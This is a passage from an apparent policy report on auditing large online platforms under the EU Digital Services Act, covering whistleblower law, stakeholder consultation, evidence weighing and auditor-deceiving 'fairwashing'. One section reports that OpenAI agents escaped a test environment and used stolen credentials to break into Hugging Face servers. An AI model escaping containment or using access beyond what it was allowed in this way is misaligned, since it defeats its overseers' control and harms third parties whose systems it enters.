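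The frauds that Dyck and his colleagues studied are a better comparison, because the company itself was usually the suspect. Of the employee whistleblowers named in the press or a court case, 82 percent lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of what it recovers, which matters most in healthcare. Employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent elsewhere. EU law offers no comparable reward for reporting a breach of the DSA.

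Falsified financial accounts are also easier to recognise than a poor risk assessment. A bookkeeper who sees an invented invoice knows it is wrong, while an engineer may reasonably disagree with her manager about whether a feature harms teenagers. Both samples leave out frauds that nobody discovered. In a later study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times.

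The absence of whistleblowers is weak evidence that a platform has not concealed a risk. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a platform has concealed a known risk, and that someone would come forward within the year in one in five such cases. If nobody does, the chance falls only to about 26 percent (0.24 ÷ 0.94).

### Does EU law protect people who report DSA breaches?

The main EU law on whistleblowing is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), or the *whistleblower directive*. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed and people who work for contractors, such as the moderators many platforms hire through other firms. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up a channel for reports, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

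Where the protection applies, employers may not dismiss, demote or blacklist a whistleblower, and a confidentiality agreement can't take these rights away. A whistleblower who copied documents is not liable for obtaining them unless doing so was itself a crime. If she shows in court that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it had good grounds.

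But the directive covers only certain areas of EU law, most of which it defines by listing acts in an annex. When the European Parliament and Council adopted the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, in 2022, they added it to the annex. They did not add the DSA, which they adopted a few weeks later. The European Pirate Party's *Consultation Response* (2026) to a review of the directive notes that the DSA was still missing in April 2026, and asks the Commission to correct this "without delay". The party campaigns for digital rights and so has an interest in the matter, but the annex confirms the omission.

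The directive narrows this gap because it also covers data protection, consumer protection and product safety. An employee who reports that a platform profiles children for advertising, for example, may also be reporting a breach of data protection law. It is harder to find a second law that applies when a risk assessment leaves out the risk of rabbit holes.

A lawyer could also argue that every breach of the DSA is covered, because the directive includes "breaches relating to the internal market" and the DSA is an internal market law. But the Digital Markets Act is one too, and legislators evidently thought they had to list it, which weakens the argument. A whistleblower who misjudges the scope may still be protected, since the directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that it applied, though this would be uncomfortable to rely on when deciding whether to risk one's job.

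National law may offer broader protection. Ireland, where most very large platforms have their EU base, protects workers who report breaches of almost any legal obligation. A moderator employed by a contractor in another country might have less protection for reporting the same facts.

Since August 2026, the directive has also covered violations of the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An employee in the EU who sends one email reporting that ChatGPT violates both the AI Act and the DSA could therefore be protected for the AI Act report but much less certain of protection for the DSA report.

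### The Commission's reporting tool

The European Commission opened an online channel for reporting DSA breaches on 30 April 2024. The Commission promised that people could use it "without fear of reprisal", according to MLex's *Digital platforms whistleblower tools rolled out by EU Commission* (2024). Insiders can send memos, emails, data or internal research in any of the EU's 24 official languages, with or without giving their names. The Commission's *Securing the Digital Space* lists recommender systems, advertising, elections and children's rights among the subjects they can report on, and says the tool encrypts what they send.

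The description covers data protection and anonymity, but not what happens if the employer identifies the whistleblower anyway. The whistleblower directive protects people who report to EU institutions only when the breach is within its scope, so the missing entry in the annex matters here too. Encryption also does not guarantee anonymity. If six people received a memo and one of them has just argued with the boss, the company may be able to guess who leaked it.

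An article in ProMarket criticises the sister tool for the Digital Markets Act because the Commission has no clear obligation to follow up a report, and people can't tell how much information it needs to act on an anonymous one. Whistleblowers also have no formal right to be heard in any case that follows. People who report under the DSA face at least one further uncertainty that those who report under the Digital Markets Act do not, because the Digital Markets Act is in the annex.

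The Commission is still the best recipient for some disclosures, because it can inspect and fine the company. But it has no general duty to tell the auditor about a tip, so an auditor could finish its work in August without knowing that the Commission had received the test results in May.

### Can an insider go straight to the auditor?

Suppose a data scientist knows that her company tested the night-time limit and dropped it. The auditor's staff are on site, reading a risk assessment that does not mention the test. The data scientist lives in an EU country that has adopted the whistleblower directive without extending its scope.

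The auditor may listen to a whistleblower, since any information can be audit evidence. But the directive may not protect her for speaking to the auditor, even if the breach falls within its scope. It protects people who report through an internal channel, report to a competent authority or make information public under certain conditions. An audit firm hired by the company is not an authority, and a private conversation with it is not a public disclosure.

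The remaining option is the company's internal reporting channel, which an outside firm may run. A recital of the directive mentions auditors as a possible choice. If the company had appointed this auditor to run it, the data scientist would be covered. But a firm that handles complaints about risks to minors would struggle to meet the DSA's independence rules if it audited the same subject. So in most cases, the directive probably doesn't protect her for talking to the auditor.

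An employee who talks to a platform's auditor might find some protection in human rights law. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC who had given clients' tax documents to a journalist. The court weighed the public interest in the documents against the harm to the employer. A confidential talk with an auditor would do a company less harm than a newspaper article, which should help the employee's case. But Halet won almost seven years after his conviction, and few people can rely on protection that takes so long.

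A whistleblower has less confidentiality than she may expect. If she has left the company, she may count as a third party that the audit report must list. The company can remove her name from the public version, but it receives the full report with her name in it.

A whistleblower would be safer reporting through the internal channel or to an authority before talking to the auditor. That still would not clearly protect her for the later conversation, and her employer could claim to have dismissed her for that conversation alone. She could instead tell the auditor only which subject to ask about, without handing over documents.

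The auditor can help protect the whistleblower by asking every team for a list of all experiments on users under 18 during the year. If it asks only for "the March test of the night-time limit", the company will start wondering who talked. The test should appear in the full list among dozens of others, and the auditor can then base its finding on the company's own records without citing her. Before she says anything, the auditor should also tell her that the directive may not protect her.

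### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows that even authorised contact with an outside examiner can end badly for staff. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

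Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected the explanations that the three gave.

| Researcher | Role | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the investigation | OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR; he says that talking to METR was his job |
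| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email; she says the company had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |
| Mikita Balesni | Worked on the investigation and on ways to monitor AI models | He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests |

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

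The two sides' accounts are partly compatible, since Korbak could have been doing his job when he spoke to METR and still have told it something a policy forbade. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time. They deny leaking to the press, and Balesni says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. An outsider would need to see the policies and the messages to judge who is right, and OpenAI has published neither.

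The letter also warned that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting outside evaluators. In late October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

The first fear has not come true. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Neither account shows that the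 dismissals were the reason.

It is doubtful that Korbak was a whistleblower. By his account, he was answering questions from a firm that his employer had brought in, not exposing wrongdoing. A platform employee whom a DSA auditor interviews is in the same position, and the whistleblower directive was not written for it. If such an employee lost their job over what they told the auditor, they would probably have to rely on ordinary employment law, without the directive's presumption of retaliation.

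The law obliges platforms to cooperate with a DSA auditor and answer its questions, which is an advantage METR lacks. But the employees it interviews may not know how far that duty covers them. Before the first interview, the auditor can ask the company to tell its staff in writing that they may answer any question and hand over any relevant document. If the company refuses, or an interviewee loses their job soon after the interview, the auditor has good reason to ask why. If someone has lost their job, it also has good reason to look more closely at what that person was working on.

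## Consulting affected groups and civil society

People affected by a risk on a platform may know things that nobody at the company does. *Stakeholder consultation* means asking these people, or organisations and experts who know their situation, before making a decision that affects them. Under the DSA, companies should do this when they assess systemic risks and choose measures to reduce them.

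### Two reasons to consult

Suppose a platform plans a filter that automatically removes posts containing anti-gay slurs. It meets several gay and lesbian associations and learns that many of their members use these words about themselves, as a joke or with pride. The filter would remove those posts too. The platform can check the claim by running the filter on a sample of old posts.

The associations can also tell the platform what they would prefer. Suppose the filter would remove one harmless post for every nine insults. No sample can show whether that is a good trade-off, because the answer depends on how much people mind the insults and how much they mind losing their own posts. Consultation can give the people who face both harms a say in what counts as a serious risk.

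A group's preference can't be wrong in the way that a claim about the mistakes of a platform's filter can, so the auditor should ask whose preference it is, as it would when a union speaks for its members. Timing also matters more for preferences. A company can learn about the filter's mistakes from a published study, but to give people a say, it has to ask them before it decides.

### What companies should do and what auditors must check

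Under recital 90 of the DSA, companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected and involve outsiders where appropriate. In *Who speaks and who is heard?*, Correia de Carvalho and Griffin (2026) point out that the affected groups need not be users. They may include content moderators, or a minority that suffers when online hatred leads to violence.

A recital is not binding, and this one contains the words "should" and "where appropriate". Correia de Carvalho and Griffin nevertheless consider it a clear mandate. They argue that it should guide the reading of Article 34, so a company that ignores outside views has not assessed its risks diligently. This argument is convincing for harms that leave little trace in a company's data, but less so for unsafe phone chargers, which a marketplace can test without consulting outside groups.

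The company may have no strict duty to hold a meeting. The auditor's duty is firmer because it comes from an article of the audit regulation, 13(1)(a)(v), which requires the auditor to check whether and how the company tested its assumptions.

Eighteen organisations, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, said in the *Civil society statement on meaningful transparency of risk assessments* that companies should publish whom they consulted, when and how they did so, and how they responded. An auditor can ask for all of this, along with internal records that a company would be unlikely to publish.

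| Question | What the auditor could request | What should raise doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the company consult? | A full list, including those who declined | Most of the groups receive money from the company |
| When? | Dates of the meetings and of each draft of the risk assessment | Every meeting took place after the company had scored the risks |
| On what questions? | Invitations, agendas and any documents sent in advance | General talks about "online safety" |
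| What did people say? | The company's notes | A list of subjects without anyone's views |
| What changed? | Drafts from before and after, and reasons for rejecting proposals | The staff who scored the risks never saw the notes |

The auditor should also call a few of the participants, because the company's notes may leave out unwelcome comments.

### Consultation in the published risk assessments

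Civil society groups have reviewed several rounds of risk assessments and found little evidence of consultation. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) reports that the companies consulted none of the nearly 200 organisations and researchers in the group and two allied networks for the assessments. The companies may have consulted others, but a company seriously looking for outside expertise would probably have found at least one of these groups or researchers.

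*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. ECNL found that X had named a few civil society organisations but had dealt mainly with governments and law enforcement. Police can tell X a lot about illegal posts, but they are unlikely to complain that it removes too many lawful ones.

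In *From First to Second Iteration*, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026) examined how seven services assessed risks to elections and civic discourse in their reports published in November 2025. They found no traceable evidence that anyone's input had changed the measures. For transparency about governance and consultation, they rated Google and LinkedIn "limited", the middle grade on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong", and Meta, TikTok and X "weak". The grades also reflect how well a company describes its internal teams, which seems to have helped Google, so they are only a rough guide to consultation.

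All these reviewers campaign for more consultation and would like companies to consult them, so they may be biased. But anyone can check their findings by looking for names, comments and results in the published reports. The bigger limitation is that a company may have better records than it publishes, and only an auditor or a regulator can check those.

The companies do describe some contacts with affected groups. In its 2024 assessments of Facebook and Instagram, Meta wrote that it had "worked to strengthen our relationships with the LGBTQIA+ community" in the EU and elsewhere regarding how its content rules affected users. In January 2025, it loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and LGBT+ groups in several countries condemned the change. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group doubts that Meta took those groups' advice seriously. Meta may have listened and decided that free expression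 mattered more, but outsiders can't tell because, according to ECNL, even Facebook's 2025 report lists only the areas on which Meta collected feedback. An auditor could ask whether Meta consulted the groups again before changing the rules.

TikTok cites its participation in RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, but ECNL notes that TikTok does not explain what it learned there. TikTok was somewhat better at showing how it used research. The Coordination Group cites a page of TikTok's 2023 assessment as an example of connecting sources to particular statements, though the group wanted more detail.

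Many companies also cite a yearly forum in Brussels. The Global Network Initiative's *Summary Report* (2025) describes the two-day forum in June 2025, which brought together more than 75 people, including staff from eight companies that run 14 very large platforms. Even twelve hours spent only on individual platforms would have given each one about 50 minutes for all its risks in 27 countries. Such an event can help people exchange ideas about methods, but it can't replace asking gay users in Hungary about a particular filter. ECNL adds that the companies did not explain how they had responded to the forum's published recommendations.

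### Six ways to influence how platforms handle risks

Correia de Carvalho and Griffin studied how civil society groups try to influence the handling of systemic risks. In April 2025 they held a one-day workshop in Paris with 14 people from digital rights groups, other NGOs, research, journalism and a content moderators' union. They also report 21 interviews, three of them with workshop participants, so the study covers about 32 people. It focuses on hate speech, abuse and harassment.

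The participants described six main ways of taking part:

- **Research.** Groups document harm or propose remedies. One interviewee had heard that the Commission did not want "anecdotal evidence", so groups that can produce statistics have an advantage.
- **Lobbying platforms.** Groups attend companies' consultations, meet their staff or email them.
- **Lobbying regulators and politicians.** Groups reply to official consultations, attend workshops and use personal contacts. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, has pressed its national regulator to set up a civil society advisory board.
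- **Strategic litigation.** Groups go to court to change a company's general practice. In October 2025, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom won an order requiring Meta to let people in the Netherlands make a chronological feed their default on Facebook and Instagram.
- **Complaints to regulators.** These are cheaper than lawsuits, but the regulator has much more freedom to do nothing.
- **Public and media campaigns.** Some participants said that companies and regulators rarely listened until they faced bad press.

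The Dutch case was about Facebook and Instagram not keeping a user's choice of feed, a problem that EY had not mentioned in its audits of the two platforms. Groups rarely sue over risk assessments as such, because lawyers generally agree that Articles 34 and 35 are too open-ended for individuals to enforce in court. Instead, groups rely on more specific duties, as in the Dutch case.

Participants considered lobbying platforms the least useful of the six. They had met sympathetic staff who were too junior to change anything or lacked the relevant information. Companies sent communications or policy staff to events, asked researchers for their findings and then never replied. Some participants felt that access had worsened since the DSA took effect, perhaps because companies feared revealing something that could be used against them. They also blamed the political climate in the United States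 under the second Trump administration. One organisation had moved resources from lobbying platforms to lawsuits and other confrontational methods.

Participants still sometimes learned about a company's policies from meetings. One participant said companies did not seem to have used these informal contacts when they prepared their risk assessments. That would explain why the Coordination Group reports that nobody consulted its members, even though well-connected groups can have the email addresses of platform staff.

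The study has no interviews with platform staff, who might describe the same meetings differently. Participants were chosen for their diversity, not at random, so the findings can't show how common each experience is. But people with very different aims made similar complaints about the platforms, and their complaints match what the reviewers found in the published reports.

### Who gets left out

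Correia de Carvalho and Griffin divide the obstacles into three kinds of inequality, using the work of the political philosopher Nancy Fraser.

*Distribution* concerns money, time and skills. Many events take place in English and in or near Brussels, which makes them expensive for a small group from Greece or Romania to attend. Most NGOs in the field depend on private funders, who influence what the NGOs work on. One participant described a funder that had paid for two coalitions with opposing positions.

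*Representation* concerns who gets invited. After the Romanian elections, about 19 Romanian organisations published an open letter criticising the platforms and the regulators. A well-connected researcher reported not recognising a single name on it. Representatives of content moderators, who know how moderation works in practice, also said that organisers rarely invited them to discussions about the DSA.

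*Recognition* concerns whether people who take part are taken seriously. Several participants thought the Commission mainly wanted evidence for priorities it had already set, such as child safety and disinformation. One organisation that works on the rights of women and trans people planned to take up children's rights as well, because this was the subject conservative politicians cared about. It hoped to raise its original concerns that way.

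A company that consulted every member of the Coordination Group would do much better than the companies have done so far, but these findings suggest it might still miss the Romanian organisations and the moderators. One interviewee said that organisations outside the group hardly seemed to exist in discussions about the DSA. An auditor should therefore ask how the company looked for people to consult, as well as how many it found.

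### Forty meetings and no changes

If the platform holds forty meetings about its planned filter and then launches it exactly as designed, has it complied with the DSA?

The law does not require a company to agree with the people it consults. The company should test its assumptions, and a test can confirm them. If the associations warn that a filter would remove harmless posts, and the company checks 1,000 posts that the filter would remove and finds eight harmless ones, it has good grounds to keep the design. It should record the result and its reasons.

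It makes more sense for the auditor to look for evidence that the company considered each serious objection and had a reason for its answer than to look only for evidence that outside input changed the measures. This company would do badly under the second standard, while a company that listened to no one could meet it by rewording a help page after every meeting.

If the company finds 300 harmless posts among the 1,000 and launches the filter anyway, the forty meetings will not excuse it. Article 35 requires it to consider the effects of its measures on fundamental rights. The meetings would make its position worse, because it could no longer claim not to have known about the problem.

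Without records, the auditor can't tell which of these happened, but forty meetings without a single change are a reason to look more closely. If each meeting independently had a 10 percent chance of raising something that ought to change the design, the chance that none of them did would be only about 1.5 percent (0.9⁴⁰). At 5 percent per meeting, it would be about 13 percent. The true chances are higher because real meetings are not independent, especially if the company keeps inviting the same people. In that case, it may have learned little more from forty meetings than it would have from five.

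The company has more freedom to depart from the associations' preferences. If every association would rather keep the harmless posts and accept more insults, and the company disagrees, it should explain why, but the DSA doesn't give the associations a veto.

### Does consultation favour well-resourced groups?

Griffin (2025) made a more basic criticism a year before the joint study. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that terms such as "civic discourse" have no neutral definition, so someone has to decide which harms matter most. Groups with money, contacts and expertise are better at winning support for their definitions. Companies can reinforce this by funding or inviting groups whose views suit them. The resulting political choice may then look like a technical finding by experts.

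Her main example is disinformation. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention it, and the recitals mention it only as an example, yet regulators and experts widely treat it as one of the most important systemic risks. Griffin attributes this to years of work by politicians, researchers, journalists and NGOs. Article 34 explicitly names gender-based violence, but several participants in the 2026 study thought the Commission paid it too little attention. The wording of the law alone can't explain this difference. That does not prove that disinformation gets too much attention, since it can clearly affect elections, which Article 34 also names.

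Defenders of consultation can reply that a flawed procedure is a start, and that standards will rise as outsiders criticise each round. The Coordination Group describes the assessments as a learning exercise. Griffin accepts part of this. She draws on the accounting scholar Michael Power's idea of *secondary risk*, the risk to an organisation if others find its risk management inadequate. A company that cares little about wrongly removed posts may still care about a fine, so critics can give it a reason to address risks to the public by showing that it manages them badly.

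After three rounds, there is little evidence of improvement. ECNL found that the later reports were better structured and easier to read, and that all the services it studied except YouTube now had a section on fundamental rights. But it saw no meaningful improvement in the content. Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy reached much the same conclusion about the second set of published reports.

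The reply therefore works only if companies face consequences for poor consultation. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin want the Commission to make good consultation an explicit criterion for complying with Articles 34 and 35, and to explain what it expects. They also recommend that regulators pay travel costs and seek out groups that do not usually take part. These proposals would reduce the advantage of well-resourced groups but not remove it. Still, without consultation the company would define the risks alone, and it has more money and expertise than any of the groups.

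### Formal complaints

If a company doesn't resolve their concerns, users and organisations that represent them can complain to the regulator in their own country under Article 53 of the DSA. That regulator may pass the complaint to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. National regulators can't enforce the duties on systemic risk themselves, but they can refer a case to the Commission.

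Some groups complain directly to the Commission. In February 2024, four organisations, including Bits of Freedom, complained that LinkedIn might be allowing advertisers to target people using sensitive data. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information the following month, and that June LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU based on which LinkedIn groups they belonged to. A representative of one digital rights organisation told Correia de Carvalho and Griffin that complaints had probably been its most successful tactic so far, although the changes were small.

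People can also complain about the Commission itself to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. In November 2025, after one such complaint, the Ombudsman found that the Commission should not presume that companies' risk assessment reports must stay secret when people ask to see them. The Ombudsman's decisions are not binding.

The UK has a more formal procedure. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, certain organisations can submit a *super-complaint* to the regulator, Ofcom, about features or conduct that cause significant harm across online services. They can complain about a single service only if the matter is especially important or affects an especially large number of people. The idea comes from British consumer law, which lets approved consumer bodies raise problems that affect a whole market.

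The main advantage of a super-complaint is that Ofcom must publish a response, while groups that write to the European Commission often hear nothing back. But an organisation must first show that it meets eligibility criteria, such as representing users or the public and being independent of the companies. An established children's charity can do that much more easily than a few parents who have noticed the same problem in their children's feeds.

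## How an auditor can weigh outside evidence

An auditor may have a leaked memo, a university's test, a newspaper article and a letter from a parents' group, all about the same feature, and must decide how far to rely on each. Auditing standards and the EU's audit regulation supply most of the steps for doing this, though no law sets out a procedure.

### From a claim to a test

Suppose a video platform tells its auditor that adults cannot send private messages to users under 16 who don't follow them. The auditor then receives what looks like an internal memo, in which an engineer writes that the block fails if the adult first comments on the child's live stream. The auditor could proceed as follows.

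1. **Record the claim.** The auditor writes down what the source claims, in words that someone could check, and notes when and how it arrived. "Adults who comment on a child's live stream can then message the child" is either true or false. "The platform doesn't care about children" is too vague to test.
2. **Tie it to a legal duty.** The claim concerns the duty to protect minors. If the company's risk assessment counts the block as a safeguard, the claim also bears on Articles 34 and 35.
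3. **Check authenticity and date.** The auditor can look for the same memo in the company's files. A genuine memo may still be out of date, so the auditor also needs to know whether the company has changed the block since.
4. **Ask how the source knows.** The engineer may have tested the block, read someone else's bug report, or heard about the problem at lunch.
5. **Look for a shared origin.** The auditor traces each item back to the person who first observed the problem. Three articles that quote one memo are one source.
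6. **Seek the company's reply.** The company may have records that settle the matter. The auditor should ask for those records as well as an explanation, without revealing who supplied the memo.
7. **Choose a test that could prove the claim wrong.** The auditor can set up pairs of accounts, have the "adult" comment on the "child's" live stream, and try to send a message. If 59 attempts out of 59 fail, it is unlikely that 5 percent or more of such messages get through, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 percent.

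The auditor sometimes needs to reverse the last two steps. A company may fix a fault within days of hearing about it, which is good for children but leaves the auditor unable to tell whether the block worked during the audit period. If a fix would destroy the evidence, the auditor should run its test first, or at least ask the company to preserve the relevant logs.

The auditor should also decide beforehand which result would count as a failure. The audit regulation calls this the *materiality threshold*, the point beyond which errors or deviations would reasonably affect the auditor's conclusions. An auditor who sets the threshold after seeing the result may be tempted to choose a convenient one. Under Article 12, the auditor must also choose its samples "without interference by the audited provider", so the company can't pick the accounts.

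Tying a claim to a duty is harder when the claim concerns fundamental rights. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) offers a decision tree for this. The assessor identifies the part of the platform involved, the people it may put in a vulnerable position and the right at stake. The assessor then considers whether the interference with that right is justified, and next rates how severe, lasting and reversible the effects are. The researchers developed the tool in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using invented users, so it is not yet clear how well it would work in a real audit.

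### Reliability rules from financial auditing

Auditors of company accounts have much more experience of judging evidence. Their main rules are in International Standard on Auditing 500 (*ISA 500*), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes a national version, *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020). The standard applies to audits of financial statements, so it is only a guide for most DSA auditors, who follow ISAE 3000 instead. It has five rules of thumb about reliability, with a warning that each has important exceptions.

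| Evidence is more reliable when | Where this fits platforms badly |
|---|---|
| It comes from an independent source outside the company | A bank knows its customer's balance, but no outsider has a full record of what a platform showed people |
| It comes from inside the company and the company's controls over it work well | A log can count every removed post correctly and still give no information about the posts that moderators missed |
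| The auditor obtains it directly | Feeds are personal, so the auditor's account may see something quite different from a teenager's, and the company may recognise the account |
| It is in documents, not only oral | Staff may write vaguely on their lawyers' advice and speak more openly in an interview |
| It is an original, not a copy | A feed exists for one person for a few minutes, so a screen recording may be the only record |

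The first rule causes the most trouble, because outsiders who study platforms are often independent but poorly informed. A bank's letter is good evidence because the bank is both independent of the company and well informed. ISA 500 notes that an independent source may be unreliable if it lacks knowledge, and tells auditors to consider an outside source's track record and methods, and whether the company can influence it.

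Another part of the standard suits platforms well. An auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts should look at unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements, where the missing debts may show up, because the recorded debts will reveal little. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know whether a platform overlooks illegal posts should sample posts that are still online rather than those the platform has removed.

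ISA 500 also says that questioning people is usually not enough to show that a control works. If two sources conflict, the auditor must decide what further work would resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. For example, if the platform's log records a message as blocked but a test account received it, the auditor has reason to doubt everything else it took from that log.

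The IAASB (2026) proposed a revised ISA 500 in August 2026, with a new definition of audit evidence and stricter requirements for judging relevance and reliability. The consultation closes on 15 December. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final version.

### How much should one more source change the auditor's mind?

ISA 500 states that evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than a single item, but it doesn't specify how much more. Auditors can use *Bayes' rule*, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how far a new piece of evidence should change an estimate. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

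Before the memo arrives, the auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the message block fails. This starting estimate, called the *prior*, might come from the auditor's experience with similar safeguards. In 1,000 such cases, the block would fail in 100 and work in 900.

The auditor then considers how likely a memo like this would be in each situation. Suppose such a memo would leak in 40 percent of cases where the block fails and 10 percent of cases where it works. The second figure is not zero because engineers sometimes misunderstand a feature or describe a bug that a colleague has already fixed. The memo is four times as likely if the block fails as if it works, so the *likelihood ratio* is four.

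Next, a university team that has never seen the memo tests the block and reports that messages get through. Suppose such a test indicates a failure 60 percent of the time when the block fails and, because of setup mistakes, 20 percent of the time when it works. The likelihood ratio for a reported failure is then three.

| | Cases in which the block fails | Cases in which it works | Chance that it fails |
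|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The memo leaks | 40 | 90 | about 31% |
| The test also reports a failure | 24 | 18 | about 57% |

There is a quicker way to do the same calculation with *odds*, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 9. The memo raises them to 4 to 9, and the test raises them to 12 to 9, which is 12 chances in 21, or about 57 percent.

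A newspaper then publishes a story based on the same memo. A newspaper that has the memo will probably publish it whether or not the block works, so the story is about equally likely in both cases. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the estimate should stay at about 57 percent. If the auditor treated the story as a new source with a likelihood ratio of four, the odds would wrongly rise to 48 to 9, or about 84 percent.

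The story might add a little if the reporter did some independent checking. Suppose a second employee told the reporter about the same fault, but the auditor can't rule out that this employee had also read the memo. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise the estimate to about 62 percent. If the second employee had seen the fault without knowing about the memo, the ratio should be much higher.

The test could also have counted against the memo. If the university team had found that the block worked, the auditor would have had 16 cases in which the block fails and 72 in which it works, and the estimate would have fallen from 31 to about 18 percent.

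Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, and the result depends heavily on the prior. Together, the memo and the test raise a prior of 2 percent to about 20 percent, and a prior of 25 percent to 80 percent. An auditor therefore shouldn't report "57 percent" as if it were a measurement. The calculation is more useful as a check on the auditor's reasoning, because it makes the auditor consider how likely the same evidence would be if the safeguard worked. An estimate of 57 percent is far too low to support a finding that the platform broke the law, but it is easily high enough to justify sending 59 test messages.

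### When a company gives its auditor cleaned-up answers

So far, the example assumes that the platform treats the auditor's accounts like any others. But a company could give auditors better answers than it gives its users, which computer scientists call *fairwashing*. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023; first released as *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*) explains why an auditor with only one source may never notice.

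Suppose a company's hiring software accepts 50 percent of men and 12 percent of women, and a rule requires the rate for women to be at least 80 percent of the rate for men. The auditor sends test applications through an interface the company built for audits. The company turns about 32 percent of women's rejections into acceptances, but only on that interface. The auditor sees 40 percent of women accepted, and the software passes. Sending more applications through the interface won't help, because the company will alter those answers too.

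The researchers found the same pattern in a simulation with a model that predicts income. The model gave women a positive result 24 percent as often as men, and changing 32 percent of the negative answers for women was enough to deceive the auditor.

Their solution is to compare some of the company's answers with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. The second source can be imperfect. In the simulation, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their first names and was right 94.2 percent of the time. In 127 comparisons, even an honest company would produce about seven mismatches, so the auditor should suspect manipulation only if there are clearly more. With 127 of its 750 queries used for comparisons, the auditor had a 70 percent chance of detecting the manipulation. With about 340, detection was practically certain, but that left fewer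 queries for measuring the discrimination itself.

The company must not influence how many mismatches the auditor expects. If it persuades the auditor that a third of all answers differ for harmless technical reasons, the auditor will not be able to tell mismatches caused by manipulation from the expected ones.

A later paper, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), studied auditors who already know what many of the right answers should be. An auditor of content moderation, for example, might have a collection of posts that clearly ought to stay online. The collection is useful only if it is secret, because a company that knows which answers the auditor expects can give answers that look both fair and honest.

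Even with secret reference data, some manipulation was hard to catch. In experiments on US employment data and photographs of celebrities, the simulated company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was easy, such as recognising whether someone was smiling, the auditor could prevent this by using more test cases, up to 5,000. On harder tasks, some manipulation remained possible because unmanipulated systems also make many mistakes, so the altered answers did not stand out. Much content moderation is probably hard in this way, since people often disagree about whether a post breaks the rules.

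Both papers describe something close to the worst case, in which the company recognises all the auditor's queries. The earlier one also describes DSA audits as if they ran through special audit interfaces, but a DSA auditor can also inspect the live service, its logs and its code. The result therefore applies more directly to researchers who have only an API, though it also applies to auditors who stay within a test environment that the company has prepared.

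The auditor can publish its method but should keep the test cases private. If a campaign group has published a list of forty harmful videos, the company may have removed only those forty, much as Meta deleted the scam advertisements that turned up in regulators' usual searches. The auditor should look for similar videos that are not on the list.

Two sources can disagree without anyone being deceitful. Meßmer and Degeling noted in 2023 that auditors must either trust a platform's API or compare its output with other data, since the API may not match what users experience. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports the same problem with chatbots, where tests through the API did not reproduce how the public versions behaved. Search tools, personalisation and other software between the model and the user can change the answer. An auditor of ChatGPT's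 search function under the DSA should therefore test the version the public uses.

### Do Instagram's figures agree with each other?

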